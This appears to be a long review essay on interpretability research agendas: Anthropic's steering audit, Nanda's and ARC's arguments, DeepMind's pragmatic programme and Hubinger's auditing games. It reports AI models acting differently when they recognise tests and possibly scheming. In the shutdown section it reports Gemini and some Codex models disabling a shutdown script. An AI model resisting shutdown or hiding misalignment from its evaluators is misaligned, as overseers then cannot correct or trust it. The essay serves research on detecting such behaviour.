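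The audit also does not show that the model was deceiving anyone. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles. The directions might also mix recognition with something else, such as ethical behaviour, though the researchers thought this less likely. In the model's ordinary behaviour, the features only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned.

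There was also evidence that Sonnet 4.5 really had improved. In a test about sabotaging research, steering raised its rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time without steering. In a test about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero even with steering. But the researchers had looked for and found only one reason to distrust a good score, and there could be others.

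They also could not compare the steered results with the model's behaviour in situations it believed were real. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project with models that researchers trained to act differently in evaluations. The researchers know how such a model should behave outside a test, so they can see whether steering brings out that behaviour.

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

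Neel Nanda had suggested this use of steering earlier in 2025, in an essay warning people not to expect too much from interpretability. He was responding to an argument he had once believed. The argument was that it would be much harder for a deceptive model to fake its internal processes than its answers, so interpretability looks like a realistic way, and to some people the only way, to be highly confident that a model is not deceptive.

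Nanda accepts that behavioural tests have serious flaws, but argues that interpretability has equally serious ones. Tools such as SAEs miss things and introduce errors. Researchers have no correct account of a large model to compare their explanations with, so they can't be sure how much they understand. Models seem to contain some clean structure along with a long tail of messy rules and special cases. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part but isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to think in ways that the tools can't read.

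Nanda's argument is strongest on whether interpretability can show that a model hides nothing. He doubts that anyone can say whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be safe. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned. He doesn't expect any current approach to achieve high reliability for a superintelligent system, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, though he is unsure what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

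One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get round this problem by building a new model from only the parts they understood, which would leave out any deception in the rest. Nanda replied that SAE reconstructions could carry over things nobody had noticed, for example in the exact strengths of the features. Another researcher said that explanations at the time covered perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain.

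Another reader defended the argument Nanda had abandoned, saying that only internal tools could distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one that gives the same answers on every test. This is a good reason to develop such tools, but it doesn't show that they will be reliable enough, which is what Nanda questioned.

Nanda concludes that unreliable evidence is still worth having if it is independent. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 40% of deceptive models and an interpretability tool misses 70%. If the two fail independently, only 28% of deceptive models get past both. If the tool catches only models that the tests also catch, 40% still get through. So a weak tool can be more useful than a strong one that fails in the same cases as the existing tests. But nobody has measured how much the failures overlap in models that are deceptive without having been trained to be.

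He suggests several practical uses for interpretability. A probe could monitor every conversation and trigger a more expensive check when it fires. When a model does something strange, such as putting a security hole in important code, people could use interpretability tools to find possible explanations, then test them in other ways. Researchers could also use these tools to improve behavioural tests, as Anthropic did.

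A researcher who works on controlling untrusted models agreed with most of this but saw two further limits. Someone who finds a deceptive model may have to convince other people, and evidence from the model's internals might not convince them. A company might also want to keep using a model it knows is scheming, with safeguards, and interpretability doesn't obviously help with that.

### Estimating behaviour from structure

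Nanda acknowledges that a fundamental breakthrough could change his conclusion. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to make one. It wants to calculate how often a model will do something catastrophic, including things it has never done in a test. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* classes ARC's programme as research for the worst case.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) writes the quantity as

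$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))\,]$$

where $x$ is an input from some range $D$, $M(x)$ is the model's output, and $C$ is a detector that gives 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. The average, $p$, is the probability of a catastrophe. The obvious way to estimate it is to sample many inputs and count the catastrophes, but this fails when catastrophes are rare. If the probability is one in a billion, a billion tests will find nothing about 37% of the time.

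Knowing the model's structure could make it easier to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and that an analysis of the model shows them to be independent. The probability of all three is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three separate probabilities takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take around $10^{18}$. But if the analysis were wrong and the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

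ARC doesn't expect people to understand these structures. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, as long as an algorithm could use it. The algorithm has to deduce its answer from the structure and cannot assume that the inputs it has checked are typical. ARC conjectures that some method of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing, and calls this the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability tied to practical value.

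In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them on any inputs. For a single neuron that turns negative numbers into zero, a formula gives the average output as about 0.399 if the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. Wu and colleagues similarly describe the activations of a whole layer by their averages, how they vary together, and further corrections for departures from a bell curve, then calculate the same quantities for the next layer.

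In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did especially well on rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for some events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with similar resources, the method estimated the probability to within 30% of its true value. However, the software often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimised it for real hardware. A more serious limit is that the networks were untrained. Training can make particular complicated departures from the bell curve important, and the method doesn't track those.

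### A network with 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, shows how much harder trained networks are to explain. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The researchers spent longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They count a network as explained if they can calculate its accuracy from its weights.

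The smallest of these networks has 10 weights and compares two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. Its answer depends on whether

$$\Delta=a_0x_0-a_1x_1$$

is positive or negative, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the two numbers. The values of $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and differ between six regions of possible inputs. In four regions they guarantee the right answer. In the other two they are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the network goes wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. From this the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

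They also applied a stricter test called surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, every surprising fact that an explanation has to check and any surprise that remains afterwards. A yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to be true or false counts as one bit. For a full explanation, the total should be no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. For the smallest network, the signs and sizes of the weights took 14 bits, the comparisons in the four safe regions took 4, and the near-equality in the other two took about 22. They thought the total of 40 plausibly matched the selection in training.

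Checking regions one at a time soon becomes impossible, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the calculation. The researchers used approximate symmetries to shorten the work for a network with 32 weights that handles three numbers, and they think they more or less understand it. The next network they studied closely has 432 weights, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have denser connections and were harder to explain. The researchers used the same idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it, or calculate the trained network's accuracy from what they knew.

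Several readers then tried to explain the network. One found that a simple formula, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest had appeared, closely fitted the activations of four neurons. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly reduced the network's accuracy. Descriptions like these would count as good results in much of interpretability research, but they don't meet ARC's standard until somebody can use them to calculate how often the network is right.

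Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. A random network of the kind Wu and colleagues studied, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, has about 330,000 weights, over 700 times as many as the one ARC couldn't explain. In a wide random network, many small effects average out, but training gives individual weights particular roles. This makes it harder to prove that a language model contains nothing dangerous. It matters much less for finding faults, since the teams that found the hidden objective in 2025 didn't have to calculate anything from the model's weights.

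In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. The essay describes the programme as two bets. One is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which the director thinks very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director puts at less than even odds. If the approach is going to fail, the director sees a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

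A critic of the programme thinks accurate estimates of very small probabilities may be impossible, though simpler versions could still help developers find rare failures. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the chosen range of inputs and count only the outputs that the detector recognised as catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a model cleverer than the detector could fool it, and treats that as a separate problem.

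## Should interpretability seek full understanding or solve particular safety problems?

The Alignment Research Center and Nanda worry about similar dangers but disagree about whether a roadmap should aim for a full account of how networks compute or for solving particular safety problems with whatever methods work. The Alignment Research Center wants explanations complete enough to calculate how often a model fails, whereas Nanda prefers partial explanations of the models people use.

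### Nineteen reasons and two critics

*A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects 19 arguments for how interpretability might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. They range from auditing models for misalignment to changing the culture of machine learning so that researchers expect to understand what they build. Nanda called these thoughts scattered and early-stage. Most of the arguments also share a weakness, because they assume that interpretability will work on the models that matter.

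In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series on what interpretability does for people who have to fix models. Its second part, *EIS II*, contains a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when a Google image service labelled some photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, a gifted interpretability researcher, finds the neurons that seem responsible and supports her explanation with five kinds of evidence. But when somebody edits the model as her explanation suggests, it starts to label gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices how few Black people it includes, and suggests retraining the model on better data, which mostly solves the problem.

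Casper concludes that engineers should judge interpretability by the same standard as other methods. In his view, a circuit, a test score and a remark about the dataset are all information about a model, and the best is whichever helps most. Casper made up Alice's part of the story, so the parable shows only that a simple method can work better. One reader replied that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars at nearly everything, and that new technologies may deserve gentler standards for a while. Casper also helped to build a stricter test, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). In this benchmark, researchers plant a hidden fault in a network and see whether interpretability tools can find it.

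Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* went further later that year. It began as a critique of Nanda's list and grew into a case against most of the field's justifications. Segerie had once given a talk on the risks of AI, followed by a presentation on interpretability, and a listener asked what the point of interpretability was. Looking back, Segerie thought the best-known methods were pretty, but had never seen anyone in industry use the ones that highlight pixels. Segerie admits that these impressions are not real arguments. Segerie also recommends other kinds of safety research, but a commenter complained that the essay mostly asserted their value. The complaint matters because the case for moving researchers out of a field depends partly on what they would do instead.

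### How DeepMind's team chooses a problem

Nanda eventually gave up the most demanding of these hopes. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained what Nanda's team does instead.

The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, to turn out well. It cannot experiment on future systems, so each project starts with a theory of how some piece of research would help. The researchers use this theory to choose a "North Star", a more tractable goal along the way. They then look for a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models to track progress towards the North Star. They judge a proxy task by whether success on it would convince them that they had come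 closer to the goal.

| North Star | Proxy task on current models | How the proxy could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop models from acting differently when tested | Suppress such a difference in one model | The intervention may itself cause the new behaviour |
| Identify hidden goals in powerful models | Plant a goal and have people who don't know it look for it | Traces of the planting may give the goal away |
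| Detect deception | Detect lies that arise naturally, such as lies about faked tests | The model may be mistaken and not lying |

The second row describes the 2025 auditing game with a planted objective. Google DeepMind points out that the investigators had a dataset containing some of the suspicious documents used to plant the objective, so a sophisticated text search could solve part of the problem. It doubts that such a search would work on a real hidden goal. A proxy can also become worse as researchers optimise for it. For example, a lie detector that responds only to phrases like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark yet miss every strategic lie.

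Once they have a task, researchers try the simplest methods that might work, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a probe. They develop new methods only if these fail. Projects can also start from curiosity. In that case, researchers explore a promising setting for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that tests what they have found. If they can't find one, the team recommends extending the period at most once.

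One project of this kind compared language models before and after reasoning training and found that they differed mainly in habits like backtracking. To test whether the difference mattered, the researchers let the earlier model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody had chosen this task in advance, but it was a useful check because the combination could have failed.

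### Why did Gemini resist shutdown?

The team's study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much simple methods can achieve. Gemini solved maths problems in a computer terminal and used a command to request each new one. It then learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it had finished them all. The terminal also contained the shutdown script, which Gemini sometimes disabled. Models sometimes did this even when the instructions said "please let us shut you down".

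This looks like self-preservation, which people have long feared in advanced AI. The team's guiding goal was to find a way to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is. Methods that examine activations took a lot of resources to use on such a large model, so the researchers started by reading Gemini's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Gemini seemed confused. It couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and sometimes it put the problems first.

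If this explanation was right, Gemini would stop resisting once it knew which of its conflicting instructions took priority. The researchers told Gemini that shutdown took absolute priority, and it complied every time. They ended the investigation there, without looking at any activations.

This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, because one clarifying sentence would probably not overcome such a drive. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the model wants to survive but also to avoid suspicion. Suppose that 95% of confused models would comply after the clarification, and half of scheming models would too, because disobeying such a clear order would expose them. Gemini's compliance would then favour confusion over scheming by only about two to one.

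The explanation may not apply to other models either. When the research organisation Palisade repeated the test, some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even after the clarification. Google DeepMind could not examine these models, but speculates that they treat the shutdown script as another coding puzzle.

The study also depended on Gemini writing down its reasons. In a companion post about research areas, Google DeepMind says the field will probably shift to models that reason in vectors instead of words. Researchers could not read that reasoning directly, so the first step of this investigation would require a tool to translate it.

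### Reasons for the change of course

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team got them to reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of features, but didn't know how accurate they had to be to be useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he didn't learn much in the first half of that year. The team learned more from particular tasks, such as the test on harmful prompts, where the autoencoders did worse than a simple probe. The autoencoders were more useful for finding hypotheses nobody had thought of. For example, one project found features that showed whether a model recognised the person or thing in a question. Changing these features could make the model invent facts about unknown things or claim ignorance of familiar ones.

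The team also came to doubt that anyone would soon reverse-engineer a whole model. Modern models write long chains of reasoning and use other software, which is far more complicated than choosing a single token. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate. The team also saw no sign that readable designs would become cheap enough for frontier models, though the results from Guide Labs have since slightly weakened this last point.

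Meanwhile, models had become more interesting to study. By 2025 they recognised tests, cheated on tasks and showed hints of scheming, so researchers could study real examples of behaviour they had previously only imagined. Time also mattered, because the team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five, in case AGI comes that soon.

The experience with sparse autoencoders is a strong reason to test a tool on tasks early, but a weaker reason to choose the task before starting the research. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is Google DeepMind's main example of pragmatic interpretability, but its steering work began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Lindsey finds tasks useful for checking a result, but not particularly helpful during the research.

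Another project Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what a model's "assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They needed that direction before they could ask whether holding the model to it would protect against jailbreaks. A two-week limit might have ended the project. DeepMind's team accepts that Lindsey's approach works, and attributes this partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover. The time limit is therefore advice for researchers without these advantages.

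### Which problems does the team recommend?

The companion post leaves out any attempt to prove that a model is safe. Google DeepMind describes its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". If a model puts a security hole in important code, for instance, investigators should find out whether it was scheming or confused, because the two explanations call for very different responses from developers. Since they have only one incident to explain, the investigators can collect evidence for and against each explanation without having to understand the rest of the model.

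The post also recommends improving the probes that monitor models in use, comparing models before and after training, automating interpretability, and searching large collections of model outputs for odd behaviour. When the team searched records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, it found some awareness of being tested and apparent frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading".

The team considers models that reason at length especially neglected. Most interpretability methods explain how a model chooses one token, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands, each of which affects the next. One way to find the important steps is to restart the reasoning from different places. The importance of a sentence $s$ is then

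$$I(s)=P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{text up to and including }s)-P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{text before }s)$$

Suppose researchers restart a model 100 times just before a sentence and it reaches the right answer 40 times. When they restart it 100 times just after the sentence, it succeeds 75 times. The sentence's importance is then 0.35, with a margin of error of about 0.13. Doing this for every sentence in a chain of 200 would take about 20,000 restarts, so this simple method can require a lot of compute.

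It also requires no access to the model's activations. DeepMind's team says its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and the team doesn't much care what people call it. The team wants people with the field's skills to work on the problems where those skills help most.

### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao of OpenAI, appeared in the same week. Gao first argues that understanding a mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming. The essay compares this to fixing software, where a programmer can add lines that print a few values, run the program, guess what is wrong and try again. With a debugger, which shows the program's state as it runs, the programmer may discover several false assumptions at once.

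Leo Gao also argues that AGI will probably be very different from current models, so researchers should look for knowledge that will still apply to it. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working than people who found it by trial and error. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods are certain to fail eventually, and that their users are hoping they will last long enough.

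DeepMind's team complains that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Leo Gao replies that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding even if they can't define it exactly. One of the two kinds of measure he proposes is to test explanations of features by replacing the real activations with the ones the explanation predicts. Tigges and colleagues later did this for one neuron at a time.

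The other tests whether a circuit is sufficient and necessary for a behaviour, as the faithfulness and completeness scores of Arora and colleagues do. A stricter version, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if an attention head only detects that a name occurs twice, swapping in its activations from another sentence with a repeated name in the same position should preserve the behaviour. If it doesn't, the head does something the explanation omits.

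Researchers have little reason to use a stricter measure if it makes a new circuit look no more impressive than an old one. Leo Gao thinks the field should give more credit for rigour. DeepMind's team objects to judging ambitious work this way at all, and wants ambitious researchers, like everyone else, to show that their explanations help with a task.

### Can anyone hold a whole model in mind?

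A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked what full understanding would mean. The commenter considered it unattainable if it means that one person can answer any question about a model, because the world is very detailed, models absorb much of that detail, and nobody could remember it all.

Perhaps the person only needs to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time, by looking up the relevant parts of the model and ignoring the rest. The commenter replied that this doesn't avoid the problem, because the person would still have to show that nothing in the ignored parts changes the answer. This is the difference between best-case and worst-case transparency in Hubinger's tree.

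A more modest hope is to get answers that are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods, though not certain. The commenter had once been more optimistic about this, but thought components that compensate for or work against one another made it hard in practice. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call this goal ambitious. Still, the commenter wanted most of this research to continue, because it may produce new tools and seems more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

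Another response to the objection is to let software handle the detail. The Alignment Research Center doesn't need people to read its explanations, and Steinhardt wants AI assistants to answer questions about them. Both ideas avoid the limits of human memory but require people to trust the algorithm or the assistant.

Another commenter defended the ambitious programme without requiring full understanding. When developers act on a signal of bad behaviour, they select for models that hide it, which limits how useful pragmatic methods can become. Deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of the behaviour, and might be harder to evade. The commenter thought such research was worth doing if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By this standard, finding a circuit in a small model may be promising even if nobody can use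 the result yet.

### Are circuits the wrong level of explanation?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the mechanistic programme is based on a mistaken view of what kind of system a neural network is. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he and Hiscott compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. In a complex system, a huge number of parts affect one another weakly, and the important patterns may be visible only at a higher level.

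They also argue that any explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out part of what an advanced model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If a kilobyte could capture what the model does, they reason, nobody would have needed such a large model. The explanation will tend to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

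This is a strong argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but not against a short explanation of one answer or of a general method. "The model looks up the state and then its capital" is a short description of a mechanism, even though the list of states and capitals the model has learned is much longer. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, because an explanation that works on ordinary inputs may fail on the unusual ones that matter for safety.

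Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record in AI Frontiers and find almost no practical return. In one example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but the components they identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Some of this record looks better now. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite neurons that respond to unrelated things, but Cammarata's later work suggests that many such neurons have one main function.

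They prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons that represent something like honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. This approach still uses the model's internals and resembles the steering in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, which came after the essay. Hendrycks and DeepMind's team therefore recommend similar tools, although Hendrycks is more confident that the mechanistic approach will fail.

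In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts (2025) of Stanford University argues that people designed neural networks and can inspect every part of them, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, so complexity alone is no reason to stop. But biologists also study cells and organs without deriving them from molecules, as Hendrycks would recommend.

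Potts argues that interpretability has already improved models, contrary to what some critics say. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to improvements in an architecture that competes with the transformer, and studying how transformers represent word order helped them handle much longer texts. Potts counts such informal analysis as interpretability. This makes the field's record look better, but it doesn't show that circuits or sparse autoencoders deserve particular credit.

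Potts finds it hardest to answer the criticism that interpretability hasn't helped with safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts concluded in August 2025 that interpretability still had no safety success story. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is a candidate, though its result came from steering rather than a detailed account of a mechanism. If personally responsible for judging a model's risk, Potts would put most of the immediate effort into trying to make it misbehave, but would also invest seriously in interpretability for when such tests stop working.

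### Useful for what, and compared with what?

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), want the field to judge its work by what people can do with it. They call research actionable if its insights guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability, and they define actions as decisions that people would not have made without the insight. They rate research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action works. A paper that says its findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both.

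Under their checklist, researchers should define the problem they eventually want to solve, identify who could act on the result, and propose a concrete action. They should then try the action themselves, using realistic models and data. Finally, they should check that it beats standard methods such as prompting, works in other settings, does no damage elsewhere, and gives its audience usable explanations. The shutdown study does well on much of this list. It tested a specific change to the instructions on a commercial model, though the follow-up with Codex shows that the change may not generalise.

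Orgad and colleagues blame the lack of such work partly on incentives, since a new method can be enough to get a paper published. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues' idea of usefulness is broader than DeepMind's and includes improvements unrelated to safety. One of their examples is a project that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

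The computer scientist Jessica Hullman thinks both programmes are too vague about what a task is. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, she gives the example of an auditor who has to judge whether a model's training data included toxic comments. She says researchers should specify what might be true (the data was toxic or it wasn't), what the auditor can do (flag the model or not), what evidence the auditor sees, and how they will score each decision. They also need to know how often each combination of evidence and truth occurs.

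They can then calculate how much the evidence is worth to an ideal decision-maker:

$$V=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid x]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

Here $s$ is the truth, $x$ is the evidence, $a$ is the action and $u$ is the score. The first term is the best possible average score with the evidence, and the second is the best without it. Suppose half of the models had toxic data, and a correct judgement scores 1. Without evidence, nobody can average more than 0.5. If an ideal auditor could reach 0.9 with the evidence, the evidence is worth 0.4, and human auditors who score 0.62 have gained 0.12 of that. If the ideal score were only 0.55, the experiment could hardly show a benefit even from an excellent explanation.

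Hullman concludes that a different explanation usually doesn't change the ideal score. An explanation is calculated from the model and its input, so an ideal reasoner who has both could already work out everything in it. The explanation can only help real people get closer to the ideal. This holds if the reasoner already has the model. An auditor who sees only a model's replies could learn something new from its activations, so researchers have to specify what the auditor can access.

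Hullman also warns against scoring people by a rule they didn't know about. Suppose researchers tell auditors that missing a toxic model is ten times as bad as a false alarm. A sensible auditor will flag any model with more than about a 9% chance of being toxic. If the researchers then count only correct answers, that auditor will seem careless, and the researchers may wrongly blame the explanation.

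### Do proxy tasks crowd out understanding?

Some critics think the pragmatic programme will not be able to keep pursuing both of its aims, explaining models and improving scores. Interpretability methods take extra effort because they use a model's internals, but pragmatic researchers compare them with methods that don't. These critics expect only projects that improve a score to survive this comparison, whether or not they explain anything. Natural-language autoencoders, for example, can be useful even though nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence.

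Google DeepMind replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Examples include finding a planted goal and predicting an intervention's effect. In one case, researchers hypothesised that a single direction in a model's activations controlled whether it refused harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it did. The team also says that research meant to explain something doesn't always have to beat other methods, provided that it makes predictions that could fail.

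This answers the objection in principle, but in practice much depends on which tasks people choose. A team that only measures how often a monitor catches bad behaviour will learn which monitor to use, but perhaps not why it works. Including some tasks that require a correct explanation, such as predicting behaviour in an unfamiliar setting, would reduce this risk. Such tasks would not help research whose first testable prediction is years away.

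One commenter on DeepMind's essay thought this was often true of the most important research. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and might have done worse if they had considered only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) responded to Nanda with a story about Venetian glassmaking. Orgad and colleagues summarise Bau as arguing that researchers should follow their curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful.

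Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. Famous discoveries are also a biased sample, since people remember Darwin but not the curious researchers who found nothing. DeepMind's team accepts that some of the field should do open-ended research, though its members disagree about how much. They expect researchers to do more than enough of it anyway, because many find it the most appealing kind of work.

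### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Part of the dispute is about when dangerous AI will arrive. If it is two years away, a programme that needs ten years of human effort will be too late. But AI systems close to that level could do much of the interpreting, so ambitious research might still finish in time. That depends on how much good interpretability work those systems can do before developers have to decide whether to trust their successors.

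Researchers also disagree about what will carry over to new models. Leo Gao expects knowledge of mechanisms to last longer than techniques that people don't understand. But simple techniques can last too. Researchers have used probes and steering vectors on several generations of models. They could test which lasts longer by applying a circuit and a steering method from one model to its successors, without adjustment, and seeing which fails first. A successor that reasons in vectors instead of text would be a harder test than a larger transformer.

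The benefits of basic science are much harder to measure. Lindsey's results show that unplanned exploration can produce useful findings within months, but they came from a team with unusual access to new models. A general estimate would require following many exploratory projects from the start, including the ones that fail, and comparing them with projects that began with a task. That comparison could still be unreliable, because a single breakthrough might be worth more than everything else in the sample.

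People who agreed on all of this could still disagree about what the next researcher should do. DeepMind's team wants ambitious research to continue as "one bet among several", but argues that an additional researcher would probably achieve more with the pragmatic approach. Leo Gao says the point of research is to make big bets with big payoffs. A project with a 5% chance of a result worth 100 has the same expected value as one with a 50% chance of a result worth 10, and a field with enough people can do both.

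The right division also depends on how many people already do each kind of work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, but that estimate alone isn't enough to decide whether another researcher should join them. DeepMind's team finds it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded, partly because many researchers follow their curiosity without trying to explain a whole model.

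## Have roadmaps changed what is studied and funded?

The best evidence that a roadmap changed what is studied or funded is a researcher or funder saying that it changed their decision. A citation is weaker evidence. Work that follows a roadmap's advice without mentioning it is weaker still, because the roadmap and the work may have a common cause, such as a new kind of model that many researchers wanted to study.

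Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* has influenced how at least one later project was described. A 2023 report of early experiments on small language models links to the post and uses its name for the tree's second level, "training process transparency", in the title. This is stronger evidence of influence than an ordinary citation, but the researchers might have done the same work without the tree.

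### Auditing games from 2019 to 2025

In *Automating Auditing* (2021), Hubinger credits the auditing game to Olah's team at OpenAI, which had played it with image models. He proposed playing it with language models, which he expected to be closer to human-level AI than anything else researchers could study. He also wanted a language model to eventually take over the auditing.

In Hubinger's version, a judge describes how a model should behave, an attacker alters the model so that it no longer fits the description, and an auditor tries to identify what is wrong. In one of his examples, the attacker trains a model on media from one side of politics. The auditor notices that the model talks about politics too often but misses the bias, and gets a medium-low score. In another, the attacker tries to remove everything a model knows about transformer-based language models. The auditor reports that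 the model doesn't know what a transformer is, and gets a high score because the attacker had failed to remove the rest of that knowledge.

The auditor may examine the model's internals and run it on any input, but may not see its training data. Hubinger allowed unrestricted testing because he wanted to find out whether interpretability tools were useful. If the rules had banned ordinary tests, the tools would have looked necessary even if they were not.

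Hubinger wrote the proposal for Redwood Research, then a new AI safety organisation. A year later he quoted it in the tech tree to explain worst-case transparency, and recommended auditing games as a way to work on level 4. The credit is explicit up to this point, but Hubinger wrote all the documents, including the 2019 account of Olah's views, and the OpenAI team was playing the auditing game before he wrote any of them. The record therefore shows one researcher developing a colleague's idea, not strangers being persuaded by a roadmap.

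Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists Hubinger and Olah, along with many others, as authors on the 2025 experiment in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. This is good evidence that the experiment grew out of the earlier proposals. LessWrong's *AI Auditing*, a forum page formerly called "auditing games", also groups the 2021 proposal, the tree and the experiment together, but forum editors may group posts just because they are similar. But since two of the idea's main supporters worked on the experiment, it might have happened even if Hubinger had never published the tree.

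The experiment also departed from the rules Hubinger proposed in 2021. Investigators could search training documents connected with the planted objective, which those rules would have withheld. Google DeepMind later criticised this access.

The second half of Hubinger's proposal was to automate the auditor by training a language model on many examples of altered models, each paired with a description of the alteration. One reader thought this was a good long-term goal but intractable with the models of 2021. By 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent auditing 56 models, but instead of training it as Hubinger described, they gave tools to a general-purpose model that could already plan an investigation. Activation oracles are closer to his suggestion, since researchers train them specially for the job. Automated auditing therefore arrived partly because AI systems became more capable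 in general, which would have happened without an interpretability roadmap.

The last step, from auditing games to the tests of internals that companies report when they release new models, is the least connected to the earlier proposals. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no attacker and no planted fault. Jack Lindsey co-authored the paper on the 2025 experiment, and his team did the steering work in the audit, so experience with the game may have helped, but Lindsey says that the steering work began with curiosity.

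One reader said the 2021 proposal had changed their mind. They had thought interpretability was important but too daunting to be useful in time, and the post convinced them that interpretability had a framework that could scale. This reader was not a technical researcher, so the post changed their opinion of the field but did not change a research project.

### Level 7 as a condition for confidence

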